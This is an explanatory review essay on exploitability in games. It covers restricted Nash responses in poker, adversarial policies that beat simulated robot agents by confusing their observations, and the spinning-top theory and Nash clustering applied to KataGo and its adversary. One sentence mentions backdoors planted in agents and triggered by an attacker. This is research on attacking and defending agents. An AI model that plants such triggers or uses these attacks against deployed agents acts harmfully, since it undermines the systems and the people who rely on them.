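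For the 40/30/30 player and *p* = 0.9, the restricted Nash response is to play paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third, and never scissors. It earns 0.067 a game, two-thirds of what "always paper" earns, but is only a third as exploitable. Choosing at random before each game between "always paper" and the equilibrium strategy is less efficient. Choosing "always paper" a third of the time gives the same exploitability as the restricted Nash response but earns only 0.033 a game.

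For Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues chose *p* separately for each target so that the exploitability of the counter-strategy within the abstraction was close to 100 millibets per hand. The table gives results in millibets per hand, and "others" means the average over the seven opponents other than the target:

| Target | Best response vs target | Best response vs others | Restricted response vs target | Restricted response vs others | CFR5 vs target |
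|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 | 17 |

Against the two weakest targets, A60 and A80, the restricted responses gave up more than 70% of the gain but still won several times as much as CFR5 did. Against the near-equilibrium S programs, they gave up almost nothing. The restricted response to S1239 won slightly more than the best response, which is possible because the best response is best only against the model of the program, not against the program itself.

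S1239 and S1399 came from the same equilibrium calculation and differ only in how long it ran, but the best response to S1399 won only 75 from S1239, about 30% less than S1239's own best response won. For the restricted responses, the corresponding drop was 6. Johanson and colleagues conclude that the restricted response has to rely on weaknesses that the two programs share. The full best response apparently also used details specific to one of them.

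In another test, an adaptive player chose between four counter-strategies during 1,000-hand matches against two unfamiliar competition programs that other people had developed. It won more from these programs than a near-equilibrium strategy did when its options were restricted responses, but it did poorly when its options were best responses.

Li and Huang's exact results show how favourable the trade-off can be. Against an opponent that called much too often, a restricted response with *p* = 0.5 and a perfect model got 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. The curve was different for other opponents, and the mildest one offered almost no gain at low exploitability. Li and Huang also compared a restricted response with a coin toss between the best response and the equilibrium strategy, using the same imperfect models for both. At *p* = 0.5, the coin toss had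 an exploitability of up to 2.04 chips a hand, against about 0.15 for the restricted response. (Their version applies *p* separately at each decision instead of once per hand.)

Li and Huang also tried an opponent that first shows an obvious weakness and then switches to a best response against whatever the program does to exploit it. A program with no limit on its exploitability lost an average of 1.25 chips a hand to this opponent. Their method, which calculates the exploitability of each new strategy and rejects any above a fixed limit, lost 0.009.

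#### When the model is wrong

Some of the fragility comes from errors in the model of the opponent. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) tested restricted responses against an aggressive program modelled on one called Orange, which a perfect counter-strategy in the same abstraction could exploit for only 28 millibets per hand. Raising *p* improved results against the model but eventually hurt results against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising *p* made the counter-strategies both easier to exploit and worse at exploiting Orange. A million hands of Orange playing against itself were no use, because Orange never reaches some situations in its own games, and in those situations the model defaulted to calling.

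Their solution replaces the single *p* with a separate probability for each situation. If the researchers have never seen the target in a situation, the probability is zero and the counter-strategy prepares for the worst there. In one version, the probability rises in proportion to the number of observations and reaches its maximum at ten. Raising the maximum no longer made the counter-strategies worse against Orange, and even the self-play data became useful.

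A counter-strategy can therefore fail against other opponents for two reasons. It may rely entirely on a tendency that only its target has, or it may not have learned how to play in situations its target never reached. The second problem also affects the Go adversaries.

More recent work mostly agrees with the 2007 result. *StratFormer* (2026) repeats the warning that a best response can become highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong. The results in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) seem more encouraging. Its trained agent wins more from weak opponents than a baseline agent does in two small poker games, and in Leduc it also comes close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy. But breaking even against an equilibrium strategy does not prove that an agent is safe, because always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors does the same and is as exploitable as a strategy can be. The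 agent may be hard to exploit, but showing this would require computing a best response to it.

#### What poker leaves open

Poker hides information, so a good player has to be unpredictable. Players who always raise with strong cards and never bluff give away what they hold. Equilibrium play depends on careful mixing, so a player who concentrates on one opponent's habits nearly always becomes exploitable by another. In Go, both players see the whole board, and a perfect player wouldn't need to randomise. The poker results show that a counter-strategy can play badly even when a computer calculates it almost exactly, but they don't show that an adversary in Go had to play badly.

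The seven targets were also far from superhuman, and the win rates measure how large each target's weakness was but don't identify it. A program that calls slightly too often makes a consistent mistake, but it may not misunderstand anything about poker. Johanson and colleagues' results therefore help to explain why counter-strategies play badly, but they can't settle how fundamental a victim's fault is.

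### Robots that win by falling over

Victim-play, the method that produced the Go adversaries, grew out of an attack on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that another team had trained to compete in a physics simulator. Each agent uses a neural network to control a jointed body, based on the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

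The victims had trained by self-play against older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The adversaries trained against a frozen victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. They could observe the victim's actions but not its network weights, and they were rewarded only for winning, at the end of each contest.

In a contest called You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start facing each other. The runner wins if it crosses a finish line behind the blocker, and otherwise the blocker wins. An ordinary blocker, which tries to get in the runner's way, won 47% of contests against the victim. The adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, the adversary played goalkeeper and also won most contests without getting up.

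#### Blinding the victim

There are two ways a blocker on the ground could beat a runner. It could be a physical obstacle, or its position could be an input that makes the runner's network choose bad movements. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues made a blinded copy of the runner. They replaced the part of its input that describes the opponent's position with a constant, a typical starting position, and left everything else unchanged. They then tested the same blockers against both runners in You Shall Not Pass:

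| Blocker | Win rate against the sighted runner | Win rate against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The ordinary blocker did better against the blinded runner, which could no longer see it coming. The adversary had won most contests against the sighted runner but lost 99% of them against the blinded one. Its body was still lying in the same simulated world under the same physics, so if it had been winning by physically blocking the runner, the blinding would not have helped. The runner could reach the finish line all along, but its own reaction to the information about the adversary's joints had stopped it.

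The test against an ordinary blocker is necessary because, without it, the blinded runner might simply have been a better runner. Against this blocker, which really got in its way, the runner did 31 percentage points worse when blinded. Seeing the opponent was therefore useful in normal play and harmful only against the adversary.

The results also form a cycle. The adversary beats the sighted runner, the sighted runner narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, the ordinary blocker beats the blinded runner, and the blinded runner beats the adversary. Gleave and colleagues found this surprising because running and blocking look like contests that the better player reliably wins.

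The pattern was clearest in You Shall Not Pass, but Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in the other contests.

#### Why the runner falls

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims fail whenever an opponent does something unfamiliar, using one opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of contests in You Shall Not Pass, so unfamiliar behavior alone does not beat the runner. In Kick and Defend, however, they won between 30% and 50%. The kickers were evidently fragile in general, which makes the adversary's success in that game less informative.

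Gleave and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to the activity seen against a normal opponent. Under this model, activity against the adversary was the least likely, but activity against the random opponent was only slightly more likely. Since the random blocker hardly ever wins, unusual activity can't be the whole explanation. The adversary's training must have found the particular unusual positions that lead the runner to make mistakes.

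The rules of the contest affect how much skill an adversary needs. In a sumo contest between humanoids, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of contests while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of contests, less often than ordinary opponents did. An adversary that must stay upright has fewer ways of confusing its victim, and perhaps has to learn more about the contest.

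Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. They found that the sumo adversary did much worse when both robots had four-legged bodies, which meant the victim observed 15 numbers about its opponent instead of 24. But the two bodies differ in other ways, and a four-legged robot is probably harder to topple. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an attack on robots that observe only a few numbers, in which a simulated person learned to make a robot freeze by loitering near a corner. The robots had trained only with a person who moved at random, so they were easier targets than agents trained by self-play, but the result does suggest that agents with few inputs can still be vulnerable.

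#### Training against the adversary

Gleave and colleagues then continued training the runner against the adversary, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. When the runner trained only against the adversary, it forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. When it trained against both, the ordinary blocker's win rate rose only from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that help against normal opponents but are easy to manipulate.

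New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first one had. They still lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner. The extra training seems to have stopped adversaries from winning by confusion alone, so that the new ones had to use physical contact. Gleave and colleagues see this change as a reason to try this training on a larger scale.

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) describes a stronger attack on agents in two-player contests and reports that victims retrained against it also become substantially more resistant to adversaries produced by other training methods. Facing those adversaries is still a weaker test than facing a new one trained against the retrained victim.

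*PolicyGuard* (2026) still uses several of the robot contests, to test a defence against backdoors, which are failures that an attacker plants in an agent and later triggers with a chosen signal. That doesn't test whether agents without a planted fault misread their opponents. The blinded-victim experiment appears to have had no published replication or challenge in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence for its result still rests mainly on the original team's work.

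#### What the robot contests leave open

The robot victims were state-of-the-art agents in 2019, but they were not superhuman, and a human runner could easily get past a blocker lying on the ground. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent that outplays every human would make a similar mistake. The robots also act directly on the output of their networks, while KataGo can check its network's output by searching millions of positions.

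The mistakes also differ. The runner loses to an opponent that poses no real threat and does better when it ignores that opponent, whereas KataGo loses its ring-shaped groups to a real threat that it should have answered. The blinding test has no direct equivalent in Go, because the opponent's stones are part of the position and a player who can't see them can't play. The closest test would be to change a few stones at a time and see when KataGo's judgement recovers.

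## The spinning-top theory of strategy space

Gleave and colleagues didn't expect to find a cycle among their robots. Go also looks like a game that the better player reliably wins, and an influential theory gives a reason to think it is one, at least among strong players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy have many cycles among mediocre strategies and few among the best. Part of the theory has been proved, but the part that bears on KataGo is a conjecture.

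### The shape

The spinning-top theory represents every possible strategy for a game as a point inside a spinning top. Height is general strength, and the width at each height is the amount of cyclic play among strategies of that strength. The shape is narrow at both ends and wide somewhere in the middle.

Czarnecki and colleagues attribute the spinning-top shape to two features that they think a game needs if people are to keep playing it. First, players must be able to improve with practice and start beating less experienced people, which requires a strong transitive element. Second, the game must allow different styles of play with their own strengths and weaknesses. In chess and Go, some openings do well against particular openings without being better in general, so two players of similar strength can have lopsided results against each other. The researchers argue that style matters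 less as players improve, until skill decides nearly everything.

The bottom is narrow because the strategies there are built to lose, and losing to every other strategy is hard enough that few strategies do it. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game with this geometry a Game of Skill. Rock-paper-scissors is not one, because practice doesn't make anyone better at it in general.

To draw the top for a real game, one has to measure its height and width. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest average win rate as one measure of height and the length of the longest cycle as one measure of width. Elo ratings are a less reliable measure of height than they seem. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that Elo fails to recover the ranking component of some simple games that have no cycles. Elo can also mispredict win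 rates among perfectly transitive players. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, ratings that fit the first two results imply that A beats C 69% of the time.

### How players can signal to each other

The theorem, which is about the wide part of the top, is that sequential games contain enormous cycles. The proof constructs these cycles from players who recognise each other by their opening moves.

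A game is *n*-bit communicative if each player can send the other *n* bits of information through its moves before a win or a loss becomes impossible. One bit is a choice between two options, so *n* bits can distinguish 2<sup>*n*</sup> senders. Rock-paper-scissors is 0-bit communicative because the only move settles the result. A game with three moves in all and two options at each move can be 1-bit communicative if the result depends on the last move, since each player may have a free choice before the outcome is fixed.

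Theorem 1 of Czarnecki and colleagues concerns tables of wins, draws and losses. Take any such table for 2<sup>*n*</sup> players (rounded down to a whole number), with the one condition that if *i* beats *j* in the table, then *j* loses to *i*. In any game that is at least *n*-bit communicative, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strategies whose results against each other match the table exactly. Each pair plays twice, swapping sides, so moving first gives nobody an advantage. The proof takes four steps:

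1. Number the strategies and write each number as a code of *n* bits.
2. Have every strategy start by playing moves that spell out its own code. By the definition of *n*-bit communicative, both players can finish doing this while either of them could still win or lose.
3. Give every strategy a copy of the table. Once the codes are out, both players know who they are facing, and they look up the result that the table assigns to them.
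4. Let them play a sequence of moves that leads to that result, chosen by a rule they all share, such as taking the first suitable sequence in a fixed list. The player who is supposed to lose cooperates in losing.

Go illustrates this because a player can resign at any time. Suppose one strategy always opens in the top left corner, a second in the top right and a third in the bottom left. After one move each, each player can identify the other's strategy. If the first resigns to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, they form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, and none of them requires any knowledge of Go beyond where stones may be placed.

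The table can contain any results, so it can contain a very long cycle. Suppose each strategy beats all lower-numbered ones, except that the last loses to the first. Then each strategy after the first beats the one just before it, and the first beats the last, which makes a cycle through all 2<sup>*n*</sup> strategies.

Czarnecki and colleagues searched the whole game tree of tic-tac-toe by computer and found that the game is 5.58-bit communicative, so for any table of results among 47 players, there are 47 tic-tac-toe strategies that produce it. Go is too big to search this way, but a lower bound is enough. If each player keeps to its own half of the board, it can fill about 180 points in any order. There are 180! such orders, more than 2<sup>1000</sup>, so Go is at least 1,000-bit communicative and has a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. That number has 302 digits and is far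 larger than the number of possible Go positions. For video games such as StarCraft, limited to ten minutes of play, their lower bound is 36,000 bits, or one bit for each of 60 actions a second.

### What the theorem leaves open

The strategies in these cycles don't play to win. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the thick middle of the top, well below competent players and above those who lose on purpose, and note that people are unlikely ever to play this way. The theorem establishes that long cycles exist, but they say it does not prove that real games have the shape of a top, since it doesn't show that cycles become rarer among stronger players. For that they rely on tests with data from nine games.

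The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) and published its reviews. One reviewer objected that the paper's construction seems to work in almost any sequential game, even one with randomly assigned results, so it can't explain what makes the games people like special. The reviewer added that the paper gave no theory of how large cycles are at different levels of strength.

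If every legal strategy counts, cycles reach almost to the top. Suppose a strong player always gives the same answer to the same position, and perfect play could beat it with either colour. Someone could write down one winning game against it as Black and one as White. A program that follows these two scripts, and resigns as soon as its opponent departs from them, beats the strong player every time. It loses to any beginner who plays a different move, and the strong player beats the beginner, which completes the cycle. The hypothesis can therefore hold only if width means cycles among players of similar general strength, or if strategies that nobody would produce don't count. The Go adversary is harder to set aside than this scripted program, because it wins from many different positions and an ordinary training method produced it.

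The same reviewer wondered whether such cycles depend on the opponent being predictable. In a game like Go, where nothing is hidden, a best response to a player that gives every legal move some chance would need an answer to every move, and the reviewer thought this might make every best response an improvement. The earlier trap example shows why it doesn't. Setting the trap can be the best response to a player that rarely finds the escape, but it is a blunder against anyone who usually finds it. A varied opponent forces an adversary to learn about more positions, but a bad gamble can still be the best response to it.

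Later theory offers one possible reason for the narrowing. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) shows that groups of similar competitors approach a perfect hierarchy, provided that small changes in the competitors cause small, smooth changes in their results. Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, and if results depend linearly on the players' traits, each player has a score and the higher score wins. If the best players of a game all come to play alike, this would make the results among them transitive. It would also explain why successive versions of KataGo could form an orderly ranking. But an adversary that starts from random weights and trains only against KataGo does not play like KataGo, so the argument gives no reason to expect orderly results between them.

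### Layers

Czarnecki and colleagues begin with a simplified version of the shape to work out what it would mean for training. A game is layered if its strategies divide into groups, called layers, ranked from best to worst, such that every strategy in a layer beats every strategy in the layers below it. In a Game of Skill, the layers must also grow in size from the top down to some widest layer and then shrink.

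In a layered game, every cycle must lie inside a single layer. Each strategy in a cycle beats the next one, and no strategy beats one in a higher layer, so the cycle never moves up. It can't move down either, because it would then have to move back up to return to where it started.

Layers are therefore easy to reason about, but a single upset can merge them all. In the table from the proof, each strategy beats all those with lower numbers, except that the last loses to the first. That one exception puts every strategy into one cycle and so into one layer. The full set of strategies in any finite game always counts as a layer, and when it is the only one, the division tells us nothing.

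### Nash clusters

Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser division for real data, called Nash clustering. They start with a payoff table and find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each side picks a player from the table. Every player with positive weight in that equilibrium goes into the first cluster. They then delete those players and repeat the procedure until nobody is left. A table can have several equilibria, so they choose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads its weight most evenly, to make the result unique. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) uses the same rule to cluster human games.

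A cluster's number serves as its height, and the number of players in it as its width. Czarnecki and colleagues compare two clusters using relative population performance, a measure from *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019). Each side has a group of players and picks one at random, using probabilities it chooses. The measure is the average result when both sides choose those probabilities as well as possible.

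By Theorem 2, a cluster at least breaks even, on this measure, against any cluster that comes after it. An equilibrium strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game at least breaks even against every player in the table, and when the procedure forms a cluster, all the later clusters are still in the table. Playing the earlier cluster's equilibrium mixture therefore guarantees at least breaking even against any player from a later cluster.

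This ranks whole clusters, so an individual in a high cluster can still lose every game to an individual in a lower one. The table from the proof illustrates this with, say, ten players. Player 10 beats everyone except player 1, and player 1 loses to everyone except player 10. Players 10, 9 and 1 form a cycle and make up the first cluster, and the equilibrium gives each of them a third of the weight. Players 8 down to 2 follow in clusters of one. Player 1 is therefore in the top cluster even though it loses to players 2 through 8, all in lower clusters. The measures of width also differ, since the longest cycle has ten players and the largest cluster has three.

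### KataGo, the adversary, a professional and an amateur

A table with four players shows where Nash clustering puts the Go adversary. The players are KataGo (K), the adversary (A), a professional (P) and an amateur (M), and a payoff is the share of games won minus the share lost. The adversary wins about 97% of its games against KataGo, so its payoff is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. The other payoffs are simplifying assumptions, all set to 1: KataGo always beats both people, both people always beat the adversary, and the professional always beats the amateur.

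| Player | vs K | vs A | vs P | vs M | Average | Equilibrium weight | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (KataGo) | 0 | −0.94 | 1 | 1 | 0.265 | 34% | first |
| A (adversary) | 0.94 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.265 | 34% | first |
| P (professional) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 32% | first |
| M (amateur) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0% | second |

The weights follow from the requirement that every player in the equilibrium mixture must break even against it. Call the weights *k*, *a* and *p*. KataGo breaks even if *p* = 0.94*a*, the adversary if *p* = 0.94*k*, and the professional if *a* = *k*. The weights of KataGo, the adversary and the professional are therefore in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.94. Against this mixture the amateur gets

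$$-k + a - p = -p \approx -0.32,$$

so the equilibrium leaves the amateur out. The adversary, which plays at novice level, lands in the first cluster, and the amateur who beats it every time lands in the second. This agrees with Theorem 2, because the first cluster can always send KataGo or the professional against the amateur.

Czarnecki and colleagues offer average win rate and cluster number as alternative measures of height. By average win rate, the adversary is last and the amateur is third, but by cluster number the adversary is at the top. A player's cluster depends on whom it beats, and beating KataGo counts for a great deal here because no other player in the table can do it.

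Changing the assumptions makes little difference to this result. If the other payoffs stay at 1, the amateur enters the first cluster only if the professional's payoff against the adversary falls below 0.06, meaning a professional barely beats it. The adversary stays in the first cluster as long as it beats KataGo by any margin, and its weight rises as that margin shrinks. If it won only 51% of its games against KataGo, the weights would be 49.5% for KataGo, 49.5% for the adversary and 1% for the professional. Equilibrium weights are therefore a poor guide to how strong or dangerous a player is.

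The clusters also depend on which players are in the table. Without the adversary, KataGo, the professional and the amateur each form their own cluster, which gives a perfect ranking. Adding the adversary moves the professional into the first cluster, although the professional has not got any better at Go. Balduzzi and colleagues warn more generally that a player that seems to be dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet. Duplicates distort clusters less than they distort ratings. With ten copies of KataGo in the table, the first cluster still consists of KataGo, the adversary and the professional, but the extra copies make it look larger, so cluster size measures variety only if the table contains few near-duplicates.

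Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that any game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player has a rating and the result is the difference between the two players' ratings. In the cyclic part, every player's gains and losses add up to zero. For the four players, the ratings are the averages in the table, so the transitive part predicts that KataGo beats the adversary by 0.265 + 0.265 = 0.53. The actual result is −0.94, so the cyclic part contributes −1.47 and affects this pairing much more than general strength does.

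### Training against a whole population

Programs such as AlphaStar, which DeepMind built for the strategy game StarCraft II, learn in rounds. In each round, a scheduler picks one or more opponents and a learning algorithm looks for a new strategy that beats them. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that the algorithm may return a very weak, highly exploitable strategy that happens to beat them. They cite the exploits that people found against OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and the "exploiters" in AlphaStar's training. The Go adversary, which was trained to beat KataGo and does, fits this description closely.

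Their remedy is to train against a population that covers the cycle. Self-play against only the latest version can go round rock-paper-scissors forever, with paper replacing rock, scissors replacing paper and rock replacing scissors. If the population keeps all three, no new strategy can beat every member, and the training stops going in circles. For layered games, they prove that a population of fixed size will reach the top if each new member beats all the current ones and the population is large enough to fill the lowest layer it occupies. (If the whole population starts below the widest layer, it must be large enough to fill that one.)

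Theorem 3 gives the corresponding guarantee for Nash clusters. If the population contains all the members of some cluster, then any strategy that beats every strategy in the population belongs to a higher cluster. Such a strategy beats every member of the cluster, so it also beats their equilibrium mixture. But that mixture at least breaks even against every strategy that was still in the table when the procedure formed the cluster. The winning strategy must therefore have been removed earlier, as part of a higher cluster.

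The adversary passes the test for a new member when the population contains only KataGo, but fails when the professional is added, because it loses to the professional. In this small example, one strong opponent with a different style is enough to reject the adversary, so the whole cluster isn't needed.

The guarantee assumes, however, that the table lists every strategy the game allows. Suppose a new program beats KataGo, the adversary and the professional, which together form the first cluster of the old table, but loses to the amateur. Once the new program is added to the table, the first cluster consists of the new program, KataGo and the amateur. A developer who knows only the players found so far therefore can't tell whether a population covers a cluster of the full game, and listing every strategy in Go is infeasible.

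The size of the cycles is another obstacle. Go has a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies, and every cycle lies inside one layer, so some layer has at least that many members, too many for any population to cover. Czarnecki and colleagues answer that developers can use search, a suitable network design or learning from human games to start a program high up, where the layers should be small. Their practical advice therefore depends on the layers narrowing near the top, which Theorem 1 doesn't prove. The reviewers wanted a demonstration that the theory improves training. According to the meta-review, also on NeurIPS's site, the paper was borderline but accepted because its perspective might lead to new ideas.

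Some evidence suggests that populations help when cycles dominate a game. Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three methods that train against mixtures of earlier players, in two games about dividing a limited budget between several areas. With the same amount of training, the final self-play program did worst in both games. Some of the gap came from comparing one program with a whole population. When they kept every program that self-play had produced, self-play slightly outperformed two of the other methods in one of the games.

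Their best method trains each useful member of the population against the opponents it already beats or ties, to develop its strengths. They point out that this could fail if every player has a specific weakness that other players don't share, because the method will keep finding those weaknesses and fill the population with narrow specialists. A population of Go programs built this way could end up with many players like the adversary, each good at beating one opponent.

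## Payoff tables from real games and the KataGo cycle

Czarnecki and colleagues claim that cycles become rare near the top of a game. They base this on payoff tables from nine games, in which cycles are most common among middling players. Wang and colleagues think this claim conflicts with their own result, because their adversary forms a cycle with KataGo, one of the strongest Go players. Whether the two conflict depends on which players were in the tables and what the researchers measured.

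### Small board games

Even tic-tac-toe has about 10<sup>567</sup> deterministic strategies that behave differently, so nobody can test them all. Czarnecki and colleagues took samples from eight board games: tic-tac-toe, a reversed version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each game they built 2,000 players out of standard search methods:

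- 950 players look up to nine moves ahead for a way to win.
- 900 players search in the same way for a way to lose, so that the table includes very bad players.
- 150 players use Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that KataGo's search belongs to, with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations a move.

Each setting came in 50 versions with different random seeds. The seed fixes any random choices, so each version always plays the same way.

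Every pair of players met twice, with each going first once, and the table recorded the average result. The researchers removed players whose results were identical against everyone, which left about 1,000 players for each game. They then sorted the players into Nash clusters and plotted the size of each cluster against its strength. In all eight games, the largest clusters were of middling strength, and cluster size fell towards both the weakest and the strongest. The strongest clusters in 3×3 Go still had several members, which Czarnecki and colleagues attribute to the symmetry of the board.

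They ran the same analysis on games that nobody plays for fun, to check that the method doesn't always produce a spinning top:

| Game | Rules | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Elo game | Each player has a rating, and the difference in ratings decides the result | One player in each |
| Disc game | Each player is a point in a disc and beats everyone less than half a turn clockwise from it | Everyone in a single cluster |
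| Blotto | Each player divides ten units among five fields, and whoever has more units on a field wins it | Larger and larger towards the top |
| Kuhn poker | Poker with three cards and one chip to bet | Similar to Blotto |

Blotto is an example of a game that is wide at the top, meaning that its best cluster is large, because a strong player has to mix many allocations. Putting two units on each of the five fields loses to putting three on each of three fields, one on the fourth and none on the last, and that allocation also has counters.

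Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training with the players in each table. They started with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every real game, while populations above a certain size reached the strongest players in almost every case. The cycling means that these tables contain weak players that beat stronger ones, even though nobody had trained any player against a particular opponent.

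The sampling method may have made the top look narrower than it is. The seed matters only when a player's search is too shallow to settle the move. A game of tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so all 50 versions of a player that searches nine moves ahead play identically, and the researchers keep just one. There are many perfect ways to play tic-tac-toe, but few of them can get into the sample. The players that search nine moves ahead for a loss are also reduced to one version. In the middle, where the seeds do matter, one setting can contribute as many as 50 different players to the table.

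One of their calculations avoids sampling. For tic-tac-toe, they worked out how much players could still signal to each other if they had to search to a given depth, and used this to find the cycle length the theorem guarantees among those players. The guaranteed length dropped quickly as the depth increased. But it is only a lower bound, so longer cycles may exist among deep searchers.

### AlphaStar

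The ninth table contains 900 versions of AlphaStar, and its largest clusters are also in the middle. The researchers had no control over this sample because the players came from AlphaStar's own training. They caution that the table describes the strategies this training produced and not necessarily StarCraft II itself.

The narrow bottom shows the problem, because no version of AlphaStar tries to lose. Training kept adding agents that had learned to beat the earlier ones, but the earliest agents never learned to defend against the later ones, so they lose to nearly everyone, as agents built to lose would. The cycles appeared later, when training began to add "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. Czarnecki and colleagues would expect a cone with a wide base if they could sample weak players more evenly.

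### Chess and Xiangqi players

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* uses games between people because search programs may not play like people. It cites evidence that Stockfish, a strong chess program, imitates weak human players badly even when its search is shallow. The abstract mentions over a billion games, but the tables use a sample of 120,000 games a month from the website Lichess, or about 1.4 million a year. There is one table for each year from 2013 to 2020, and another for 2019 from an older chess server called FICS.

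Each "player" in these tables is a band of Elo ratings. The payoff between two bands is the average result of the games between them, with equal weight for each colour. If the sample contained no games between two bands, the researchers used the result that Elo predicts. They then looked for Nash clusters and counted cycles of three bands.

Both measures peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700 in every year and on both sites. Most players are in this range, and the researchers suggest that cycles may be one reason people get stuck there. A player at that level faces many styles that can counter their own and must learn to deal with all of them before moving up. In simulated training, a population of 50 bands was enough to reach the top, because no cluster was much larger than that. The researchers argue that the same pattern should hold for Go but did not test this.

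*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to just over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from the website PlayOK. The clusters were again largest at middle ratings. Cycles of three were most common among bands that won between 40% and 60% of their pairings.

They also report a cycle between three successive versions of a program they trained by self-play. One version beat a second 62% of the time, the second beat a third 54% of the time, and the third apparently beat the first 63% of the time. (The text names the wrong program in the last pairing.) Each pair played at least 100 games. If they played exactly 100 with no draws, a program would score 54% or better against an equally good one about a quarter of the time, so the 54% result could easily be chance.

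The tables of human games have three weaknesses that could affect the shape.

Filling gaps with Elo predictions removes cycles. A table made entirely of Elo predictions would have no cycles, and each of its clusters would contain one band. Gaps are probably most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so filling them this way could by itself make the tables look narrow at both ends.

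Small samples have the opposite effect and create false cycles. Suppose the Xiangqi table had 50 bands, giving 1,225 pairings of about eight games each. A band rated 50 points higher than another should score about 57%, but over eight games without draws it would lose more games than it won 22% of the time by chance. Neighbouring bands could therefore easily form cycles. The chess tables use many more games, so chance should matter less there.

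Finally, each rating band averages over many people. Someone with an unusual style may beat stronger players and lose to weaker ones, but this pattern disappears when the researchers combine that person's games with everyone else's at the same rating. The same would happen to an opponent like the Go adversary, which is rated about 17 kyu. Its wins against KataGo would be a few odd results among the games of ordinary novices.

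### Criticisms of the evidence

The reviewers of Czarnecki and colleagues' paper questioned the tables as well as the theorem. One asked whether a table of random winners would produce the same bell shape, since most players in such a table beat about half of the others. Another reviewer thought the fitted curve matched some games very well but AlphaStar poorly. A third saw little value in agents built to lose, because nobody would design one in practice, and suggested using random players to mark the bottom of the skill range. This reviewer also found it hard to imagine a game of skill that wasn't shaped like a spinning top.

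A completely random table does not produce a spinning top if width means the size of a Nash cluster. If coin flips decide every result, the first cluster contains half the players on average, the second contains half of the rest, and so on, so the clusters shrink from the top down. With three players, for example, there is a one in four chance of a cycle, which puts all three in the first cluster. Otherwise the first cluster contains only the best player, so its average size is 1.5.

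But adding a little structure is enough. In their appendix, Czarnecki and colleagues give each player a random strength *S* drawn from a bell curve, and each pairing a random adjustment of its own. Player *i*'s result against player *j* is

$$S_i - S_j + \tfrac{1}{2}(W_{ij} - W_{ji}),$$

where the *W*s are also random draws from a bell curve. This game does look like a top. The middle is wide because most of the strengths are near the average, which gives players there more chances to form cycles. The first reviewer liked the appendix and asked whether random games with many moves would also have both ingredients.

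The spinning-top shape is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It can arise in any game where most of the sampled players are average and some pairings have surprising results, which is probably true of most games of skill. A wide middle may only show that the sample contained more average players than strong ones.

Elo ratings are another problem. The human tables use them to divide players into bands, to fill gaps and, in the main charts, to measure height. Bertrand and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the spinning-top theory, show that Elo can put players in the wrong order even without cycles. Suppose player A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is better than both, but B gets a higher Elo rating because B's average score is higher (70% against 55%). Reassuringly, the shape stayed the same when the chess study measured height by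 win rate instead of Elo, but those charts still used Elo for the bands and the gaps.

Bertrand and colleagues propose a different test. In a general disc game, each player has two numbers, *u* and *v*, and player *i* beats player *j* if

$$u_i v_j - v_i u_j > 0.$$

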